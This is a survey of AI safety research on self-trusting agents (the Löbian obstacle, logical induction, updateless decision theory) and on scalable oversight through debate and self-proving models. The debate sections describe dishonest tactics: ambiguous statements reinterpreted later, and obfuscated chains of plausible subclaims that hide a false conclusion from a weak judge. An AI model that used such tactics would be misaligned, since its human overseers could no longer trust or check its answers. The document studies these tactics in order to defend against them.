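*Parametric polymorphism*, which MIRI researchers later renamed model polymorphism, lets the agent and its successor use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms don't specify. Its key axiom is that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose the agent must prove that the reservoir will last κ days. Tomorrow its successor will act only on a proof that the reservoir will last κ days from then. By the axiom, today's agent may conclude that the reservoir will last κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If the agent has also made sure that the reservoir will last through today, the total is κ days, as required. The successor can use the same argument to approve its own successor.

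Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the axiom's conclusion is about κ − 1, while the statement the theory proves is about κ. The axiom is true for every ordinary value of κ. It has no effect when κ is 0, so everything the theory proves holds for κ = 0. This makes the axiom true for κ = 1, and so on upwards.

The design also prevents endless delay. If somebody has to press the button within κ steps, the agent's proof must cover the case κ = 0, when there is no later step to leave the job to. The drawback is that the agent never proves that the reservoir will last forever. Someone outside the theory can see that the argument works for every κ, but the agent has the result only for the unspecified κ. The agent can also trust a copy of itself only about later decisions. It can't rely on the conclusion of a copy facing the same decision now, because there is no step between them to count.

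### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver proposed that the agent should act on assertibility, which is weaker than truth. To a theory S he added the predicate "φ is assertible", which means roughly that φ has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include "if φ, then φ is assertible", but not the converse. If φ and φ → χ are assertible, so is χ. If A(n) is assertible for every n, so is the statement that A holds for all n. A final axiom makes all the others assertible.

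The enlarged theory can then show that each line of any of its own proofs is assertible, so it proves, as a single general statement, that everything it proves is assertible. This is compatible with Löb's theorem because the theory can't conclude that everything it proves is true. Weaver also avoids the liar paradox by using a logic that does not assume "φ or not φ" for sentences about assertibility. In that logic, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible" is false, with no contradiction.

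Weaver then changes the agent's rule for acting so that if φ would permit an action, "φ is assertible" permits it too. A machine whose assistant reports a proof of φ can now act without obtaining the proof. It can also act when it has proved "φ is true or φ is provable" but cannot tell which. Either alternative ought to justify the action, but the old rule did not let the machine take it.

The change is safe if S proves only truths. Weaver shows that the enlarged theory then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. If S is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, which permits the agent to do anything.

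This works for an assistant that only thinks. Weaver points out that a successor which acts is much harder to approve, because the agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. His tentative solution again uses unspecified numbers. Agent 1 needs a proof that success is assertible c₁ times over, agent 2 needs a proof that it is assertible c₂ times over, and so on, where c₁ = c₂ + 1, c₂ = c₃ + 1 and so on without end. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, since they would have to decrease for ever. But any finite set of the equations has a solution in whole numbers, so the full list leads to no contradiction. Weaver doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has any standard solution.

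### What seemed solved by 2015

The known designs could handle both of the original test problems. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, also reports that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic facts. He shows that suitable networks of cause and effect meet this condition. But *Vingean Reflection* calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory" and sets out further problems to explain why.

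In the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult theorem φ and writes it down because its memory is almost full. When it reads the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved φ, but not that φ is true, so it has to prove φ again. Weaver's rule solves this by letting the agent act on φ without first concluding that φ is true.

The imitation problem is harder. An agent sees a copy of itself settle a difficult decision that it also faces, and could save time by doing the same. It can prove that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, but under Weaver's rule it can't tell from watching the copy how many layers of "assertible" the copy's proof involved. A commenter on the notes doubted that agents should imitate this way, because an agent told "you are about to do b" could infer that b must be safe and then do b, whatever b was. The author replied by requiring that the copy reach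 its decision without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of imitation have a beginning.

Another way to avoid the problem is to give up one of the conditions that Löb's proof uses. Ahrenbach models agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but don't always know whether they know something, and shows that Löb's theorem is not derivable in the resulting logic. This approach suits agents that learn about an uncertain world, but it doesn't help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory like PA, because provability in such a theory satisfies all of Löb's conditions.

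### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Critics on the discussion site LessWrong doubted it, and one suggested a simple design for stable self-modification. The agent accepts a change to its action-choosing code only if the change comes with a proof of safety. It therefore rejects some safe changes that have no proof, but that seemed a small loss.

Defenders of MIRI's work answered that this design was their own starting point and that the problem had never been safe changes that can't be proved safe. One added that everybody familiar with Rice's theorem knows it still lets people verify useful classes of programs. The problem arises when the changed program will itself accept further changes based on proofs, because the agent then has to trust reasoning that nobody has done yet. Limited computing power doesn't remove the problem, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for agents that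 can search only for proofs of limited length.

Each side is partly right, because they are considering different systems. A system whose proof checker never changes can keep accepting verified updates indefinitely without proving that the checker is reliable. The Löbian obstacle arises when a system has to justify building an independent successor by proving that the successor will achieve the goal. Designers can avoid the obstacle if they don't need such successors.

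A more basic objection, which Fallenstein and Soares accepted, is that real AI systems are unlikely to act on formal proofs alone. Schmidhuber had already allowed for some uncertainty, writing that a realistic Gödel machine would have to prove statements about probabilities because real hardware makes errors.

More recently, Amin has argued in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes it worth revisiting programs that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification must come with a proof, people can establish properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing. The system might even replace its proof checker with a faster one after proving that both accept exactly the same proofs. The system's reliability would still depend on the original checker and axioms, which people have to judge from outside.

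## 2013 to today: self-trust by probability instead of proof

The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model act only on proofs, so an agent has to be certain that whatever its successor proves is true. People rarely require such certainty. An engineer will usually hand over a dam if she thinks her successor will probably make good decisions. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

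### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

By Löb's theorem, a theory T that proves "if T proves φ, then φ" also proves φ. This can fail for a consistent system when "T proves φ" is replaced with "the system gives φ a probability of at least 95%". For example, a system may be able to prove that it is almost certain that 0 ≠ 1. If it can also prove that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a very low probability. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 95%, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first half is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the system would also have to prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

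T can't reason this way about proofs, because ruling out a proof of 0 = 1 would mean proving its own consistency.

Löb's argument fails at D3, the step from □ψ to □□ψ, because the system has only approximate information about its own probabilities. Suppose ψ is equivalent to "if ψ has a probability of at least 95%, then φ". With a little uncertainty about probabilities, the argument might show only that φ follows if ψ has a probability of at least 95.1%. That doesn't establish ψ, because it leaves out probabilities between 95% and 95.1%, a gap that can be made arbitrarily small but not zero.

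Losing Löb's theorem also has a drawback. If two programs each cooperate when they can prove that the other will, the theorem implies that both cooperate. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that this "handshake" doesn't carry over directly to probabilities.

### Probabilities of one's own probabilities

Armstrong's argument needs a system that can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It wasn't obvious that one could exist, since Tarski had proved that a theory like PA cannot define truth for its own sentences. A month earlier, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found a way, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their system has a symbol P for its own probabilities. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

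if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Let W be a sentence equivalent to "P(W) < 0.3". If P(W) were 0.2, the system would be certain that P(W) is between 0.1 and 0.3. It would then be certain of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(W) is above 0.3, so P(W) would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.3. The system is then certain that P(W) is between 0.299 and 0.301, but assigns only a 30% probability to P(W) being below 0.3. If it were certain of the exact value, it would also be certain that W is false, so P(W) would have to be 0, which is a contradiction.

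The proof that such probabilities exist relies on a fixed-point theorem and provides no way to compute them.

Ahrenbach goes further and drops the counterpart of D3 for beliefs from both of his Löb-safe logics. Under this axiom, which the standard logics include, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. One of his logics replaces it with Reasonable Belief, under which an agent that believes φ must not believe that it doesn't know φ. The other uses a weaker condition, Supported Belief, under which the agent must not *know* that it doesn't know φ.

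However, both logics keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. These rules lead to a contradiction if the agent can reason about self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach thinks it should. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed this in 1960 with the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know the sentence, which makes it true. But this reasoning proves the sentence, so the agent must know it. Dropping D3 doesn't help because the argument doesn't use it. The logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they also need to restrict self-reference or weaken one of the rules for knowledge.

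### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be equally sure of both. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method for assigning probabilities to such consequences before the reasoner has worked them out.

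The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list, and the reasoner posts new prices. A trader is a strategy that a polynomial-time program can write out, and the number of shares it buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices. Its possible gains and losses are those it would have under any assignment of truth values that the theorems so far allow. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

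Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for large n. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader could sell these shares and earn an average of 5 cents on each. The trader could keep doing this as earlier bets settled, so a logical inductor can't hold the price at 15 cents forever. If no efficient program can predict the digits any better, the price approaches 10 cents.

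The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues finds suitable prices by simulating more and more traders, giving each a limited budget and combining them into one. On day n it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps the trader's total gain below a dollar. Such prices always exist because trades vary continuously with prices.

A logical inductor that learns from the theorems of PA also comes to trust PA, in a limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. The inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories, if a polynomial-time program can list them, long before it could find the contradictions. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would match the first result but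 not the second. The inductor's probability for Con(PA), the full statement that PA is consistent, does not converge to 0 or 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it.

### Self-trust in the limit

Logical inductors also trust their later prices. To state the result exactly, take a list of sentences φₙ, thresholds pₙ between 0 and 1, and small positive fractions δₙ. Polynomial-time programs must be able to write out all three lists, and the thresholds may depend continuously on the market's prices. Let f(n) be a day later than n, computable in time polynomial in f(n). Let Iₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, with a steady rise in between. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

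Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Iₙ] ≥ pₙ · Eₙ[Iₙ] − εₙ,

where Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n and εₙ is an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it already considers φ at least 95% likely on that supposition.

Efficient traders keep the inductor's prices today in line with its later ones, because otherwise they could buy shares today and sell them later at a predictable profit. The inductor doesn't have to prove that its later prices will be right.

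The theorem would be false if a sharp threshold replaced the gradual rise. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the price is 50 cents or more on that day, φₙ is false, so the inductor is right not to defer to its later self.

The guarantee holds only in the limit, not on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone changes all its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. The error also matters when later confidence is unlikely. If Eₙ[Iₙ] and εₙ are both 0.001, the right side of the inequality is negative, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

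### Arguments that are not proofs

Logical inductors learn from long lists of similar sentences, but mathematicians can also form a reasonable expectation about a single question by looking for reasons. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study arguments that treat two quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. For example, a random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by 2, and this count grows without limit as N grows. The known connections between the two events raise the estimate by about 30%.

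The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but this ignores the fact that one number in each pair must be even. Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess, which further arguments can change. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and its estimates should agree with any proofs it is given. They knew of no estimator with all six.

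Such an estimator might be able to trust itself without being blocked by Löb's theorem. If it could establish that its estimates for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, Armstrong's counterexample would apply to it too. Its conclusions would also be open to revision, unlike those of a proof.

But the estimator could not assume that every further argument would improve its estimates. Suppose it is estimating A − B, where A and B both equal 5, and starts with a guess of 0 for each. Its first estimate of A − B, 0, is correct. A valid argument that A is 5 changes that estimate to 5, which is wrong until another argument corrects the estimate of B. Christiano and colleagues therefore do not include steady improvement in their list.

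### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

A logical inductor sets prices but makes no decisions, so its self-trust doesn't show that an agent would leave its own design unchanged. Demski and colleagues study whether agents that maximise expected utility would do so. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self when it can.

Ordinary agents of this kind don't always tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains $45 on average. But an ordinary agent refuses after seeing heads, because paying would then only lose it $10. So before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself as an agent that pays.

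*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, given its original beliefs, so it pays. In Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, which is a table with an action for every possible observation.

Demski and colleagues' theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, regardless of how the agent reaches its decisions. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it. For example, an agent that would rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so and then act as the rewired agent would. By Policy Fairness, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify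 itself.

The proof is short because the agent decides everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. The agent therefore doesn't meet the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

### Trusting a choice before making it

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, so an agent can be unsure what it will do in other situations, and its choices can be badly coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore presses red, even though pressing green both times would pay more.

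The first theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such traps by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. If the agent strictly preferred to modify itself in some situation, a policy with the same behaviour but no self-modification would be equally good by Policy Fairness. By Policy Coordination, the agent would then have to judge that policy's action there to be at least as good as modifying itself, which contradicts the strict preference.

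Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too. The agent trusts itself only because of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The proof doesn't show how the agent could reach that belief.

Their other theorem for UDT 1.0 gives the agent something to reason about. It considers only modifications that fix a single choice in another situation, and it makes four further assumptions:

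- Fine-Grained Fairness: fixing the other choice is worth exactly as much as pretending to fix it and then making that choice anyway.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the best choice in the other situation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair of choices.
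- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent values the best pair no less when it knows the other choice only as "whichever action belongs to the best pair". ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)

Fine-Grained Fairness implies that a modification is worth no more than the best pair of choices. Faith in Joint Argmax lets the agent replace the specific choice in that pair with the abstract description. Action Coordination implies that this description matches whatever UDT 1.0 would choose. The agent already knows it follows UDT 1.0, so it gains nothing by committing to the choice now.

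The result fits the Vingean principle better, but Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Suppose an agent can fix a pump setting today or choose one tomorrow. It expects a score of 80 if it fixes the higher setting now, but only 75 if it waits and picks whichever setting turns out to be best, so it would rather fix the setting now. Faith in Joint Argmax assumes this never happens. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

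### Why logical inductors don't yet tile

An agent with limited computing power often can't know the value of its best option in advance. Logical induction is designed for this kind of uncertainty, but combining it with UDT has been difficult because UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. An agent that combined the two and never updated would keep acting on beliefs it formed before it had time to think. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which the agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

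Another problem is the length of the agent's list of beliefs. When an agent learns by thinking, its observations alone no longer capture what it knows. Demski and colleagues therefore treat its full list of beliefs as the observation, so a policy has to specify an action for every possible list. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that describes all those probabilities is longer than any of those sentences, so it isn't one of them.

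Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian Logical Induction* adds probabilities for these long sentences, so that each day's price changes look like an ordinary update on new evidence. His conditions still allow an absurd solution in which the agent is certain every day that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Demski and Martín Soto proposed other conditions that allow a version of UDT, but not a very good one, and their work did not lead to a tiling theorem.

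*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes Faith in Joint Argmax by allowing the agent to undervalue its other choice by up to some amount ε. The agent then never prefers a modification by more than ε. The paper applies this to a type of learning agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023, and proves that the average error over time shrinks to zero if the agent's estimates come to match its actual rewards. But the average can shrink to zero even if the agent badly misjudges itself on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and it could decide to rewrite itself on one of those days.

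The proof also needs assumptions about how the agent's choices are related. One version assumes, among other things, that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in the other. Another version drops this assumption but requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent doesn't have to try the modifications themselves, because Fine-Grained Fairness gives each one the same value as behaviour that imitates it. Such exploration makes sense only if the agent faces the same situations repeatedly and none of the actions is disastrous.

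The paper leaves open what happens if the successor has its own logical inductor, with different prices. Demski has turned to a similar question. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a model in which one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents progress by AI. The aim is to find out when one inductor should trust the other.

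### Coherence without accuracy

In the tiling theorems for UDT, every expected value is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, and none of the assumptions requires those beliefs to be true. An agent that is certain that reservoirs refill themselves can satisfy all the assumptions, so it will see no reason to change its design and will let the reservoir run dry.

Logical inductors have a closer connection to the truth, because the deductive process keeps supplying theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the right answers to a list of questions arrive soon enough, the inductor's average error on suitably spaced questions approaches zero, since a trader could otherwise profit from the bias. The inductor therefore can't keep guessing too high or too low on average, but its individual answers can still be poor. Suppose a long list of sentences comes in groups of seven, with exactly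 three true in each group, and nobody can easily tell which. The inductor learns to make the seven probabilities in each group add up to about 3, but it may give every sentence a probability of 43%.

A logical inductor trusts itself just as much when some of the theorems it learns from are false. If it learns from PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent", it becomes practically certain that PA is inconsistent. It still trusts its later prices as much as an inductor that learns from PA alone, so neither inductor can use that trust to detect whether it has the false axiom.

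## 2018 to today: weak judges and equally capable opponents

One way to find errors that a system can't find by trusting itself is to have an equally capable system look for them and argue about them in front of a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training AI models this way.

Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards a model only for winning. After training, users can take a model's answer without holding a debate.

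Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, in which each side has used its best reply, rather than a full comparison of destinations. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say experiments must determine whether it holds in a given setting.

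### Following a false claim down to one number

Their clearest example is counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob then picks the half he disputes:

1. Alice claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
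3. Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second claim.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15, and the judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5.

If a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts is wrong, so Bob can always follow the error down to a single number. If Alice's total is right, she can answer truthfully throughout, and Bob has nothing false to dispute. The judge only adds small numbers and tests a single number for primality. The debate takes 300 rounds for all numbers with up to 300 binary digits.

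Irving and colleagues show that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide every question in PSPACE, if both sides play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length. Each such question can be restated as asking which player can force a win in a game of alternating moves, so the debaters play that game and the judge checks the final position. If only one debater makes a statement, the judge can decide only NP questions. The sum-check protocol also lets a weak verifier check answers to PSPACE questions, but it uses random numbers instead of an opponent.

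The result depends on the judge getting the last step right, because a mistaken verdict there reverses the outcome. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which helps only if the judges don't share the same prejudice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also drops the classical assumption that the verifier does every check exactly, and studies people who may make mistakes when reviewing a model's answer.

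Perfect play also takes a lot of computation, because Bob needs the true counts to know which half of the range to dispute. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits, which is more than 10⁴⁵ steps when n is 300.

### False arguments with no visible flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described several dishonest tactics that emerged in debates between people. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Barnes and Christiano countered this with *cross-examination*. Whenever a model makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the model, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer. If the debaters are computationally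 unlimited, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments with so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw, although both know the conclusion is wrong. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number nobody is known to have factored. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to its square root, into a million ranges and says of each that it contains no factor, which is false for exactly one range.

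Bob knows Alice is wrong, because a primality test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. But he doesn't know which range to dispute, and a random pick has a one in a million chance of being right. If he could always pick the right one, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored RSA-2048.

The judge can't side with Bob just because he is sure that Alice's argument contains a mistake somewhere. Bob's case relies on a proof that the primality test works, and Alice can equally say that this proof contains a mistake she can't locate. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, all of Bob's will be right, and almost certainly all of Alice's will be too.

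Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality. They were more concerned about physics questions, including one about an iceberg, for which they could build false arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build such a false argument, a debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the conclusion is false. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the conclusion, and repeats the process. If the conclusion is false and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater has probably included several false assumptions, which make the false conclusion easy to defend, without knowing which ones are false.

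This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in *MA*, the class of claims with a polynomial-length certificate that a randomised program can check in polynomial time. They add that experts are often justifiably confident in answers they couldn't support with an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

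### Debates that honest players can afford

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require that an honest player be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the judge need far less time than the players. They call such a debate *doubly-efficient*.

Some debate protocols treat human judgement as an oracle that the computation can consult. A model that drafts a contract, for example, may need to know how people would read a sentence. Sum-check doesn't work for such questions, because it has to turn the whole computation into a polynomial, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. IP = PSPACE is also false for some oracles. Adding a competing player avoids this problem, because the two players can narrow their disagreement down to one call to the oracle.

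The halving method also works for a computation of a million steps that uses 1,000 bits of memory. Alice states the contents of the memory at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. After 20 rounds, one step is left. If that step requires human judgement, a person supplies it.

In general, for a computation with T steps and S bits of memory, the honest player's work grows like T log T and the judge's like S log T. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. In the example, log T is about 20, so honest play takes about 20 times as much work as the computation, apart from a constant factor.

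The halving method assumes that the same step always gives the same result. Because human judgements vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for random answers, under further assumptions. They check the main theorem of this version with the proof assistant Lean. Another version covers problems in which the model has to propose a solution and then justify it.

These theorems avoid obfuscated arguments by assuming that the debaters can go through the whole argument. The reasoning must be written out so that careful people could check every step, given enough time. Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out that debaters with that much computing power could write out their entire proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human look for mistakes. The 2023 protocols improve on this by having an actual person settle the disputed step, but only during training. Afterwards, users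 accept Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection.

An opponent may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for computations that consult an oracle.

### Putting a probability on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with arguments too long to go through in full. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and show that his probability is wrong.

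In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can say that each of the million ranges has a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of containing no factor. Together, these probabilities imply that one range is expected to contain a factor, so they don't support Alice's claim that RSA-2048 is prime. To refute Bob, she would have to find a range where his estimate is badly wrong, which she can't do without finding the factor. In every other range, his estimate is off by only one in a million. Bob therefore doesn't need to know where the error is, as long as Alice can't tell his probabilities apart from the truth.

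But Bob can do the same to an honest argument. If Alice has a million correct steps and the conclusion needs all of them, he can take one in a million off each probability, and the conclusion looks doubtful again. Alice would have to win a dispute about a difference of one in a million. The theorem therefore assumes *stability*, which means Alice can divide the problem so that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer. An honest debater can then win using about as much computation as the opponent.

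The assumption is a serious restriction, since a single mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Barnes and Christiano had described a similar limit, writing that judges could trust a large argument if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Prover-estimator debate prevents a dishonest debater from winning through obfuscation, but an honest debater still has to find a robust enough argument.

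### Models trained to prove their answers

A generator can also learn to convince a fixed verifier, with no opponent and no human judge. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such a generator a *self-proving model*. The model gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's questions, as in an interactive proof. People write the verifier for one task and prove that it is sound.

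Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, for any question and any prover. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on questions drawn from a given distribution. On questions from that distribution, such a model is right with probability at least β − s. The bound s holds for every question, so a user can rely on it even for questions unlike those in training.

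Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the model proves this by supplying the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any common divisor also divides 53, so none can be larger. A wrong answer always fails. For example, 51 fails because every sum of whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

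They trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, using several methods:

- *Transcript learning* has the model imitate proofs that the verifier accepts.
- *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* has the model produce its own proofs, and adjusts it only when the verifier accepts one. The model must already succeed sometimes, so this training starts from one that has learned from transcripts.
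- *Annotated transcript learning* adds intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor, to the proofs the model imitates.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier here accepts only correct answers, but most of the answers it rejects are also correct. After plain transcript learning, it rejected 39.7% of answers, although only 1.2% of all answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were right. Learning to prove answers was clearly harder for the model than learning to give them.

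Training with verifier feedback was also slow, taking more than a month on one graphics processor, while the runs with annotated transcripts took about 75 minutes each. The models trained on annotated transcripts proved more answers than they could have by carrying out only as many steps of Euclid's algorithm as the annotations contained, so they weren't simply copying the steps they had seen.

Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning eventually produces a self-proving model, but they assume concavity, a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack. Each task also needs its own model and verifier. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. By then, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards had become a common way to train large language models, and Amit and colleagues regard it as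 an implementation of their verifier feedback. But this method usually compares the model's answer with a known one during training, which gives users no way to verify answers to new questions.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover. This could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand, but there would be no proof that the trained verifier is sound.

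### Is checking easier than producing?

Debate and self-proving models are useful only if checking is easier than producing. The researcher John Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that he and Christiano disagree mainly about whether it is. According to Wentworth, Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy, and therefore expects people to be able to delegate safety research to AI. Wentworth thinks most of the goods in his own house have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known what to look for when he bought them. He expects delegated safety research to go wrong in the same way.

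In an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argued that the intuition that verification is easier comes from NP and doesn't hold in general. He used the halting problem as his counterexample. A reply on Christiano's side was that a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems to halt but doesn't.

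A semiprime, the product of two primes, is easy to produce by multiplying two large primes. A verifier given only the product has no known fast way to confirm that it is a semiprime, which supports Wentworth's position. But the generator can also supply the two primes as a certificate, which the verifier can check with one multiplication and two primality tests. Christiano's position holds if the verifier can reject any answer that comes without a certificate.

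The reply to Wentworth conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but added that it is easy to confirm one that somebody has found. A working attack serves as a certificate that the flaw exists, which favours debate, where a second system is rewarded for finding the flaw. Another participant objected that the customer wants to know that the code has no flaws, and a failed search doesn't establish that. A formal proof could, but Wentworth points out that stating exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

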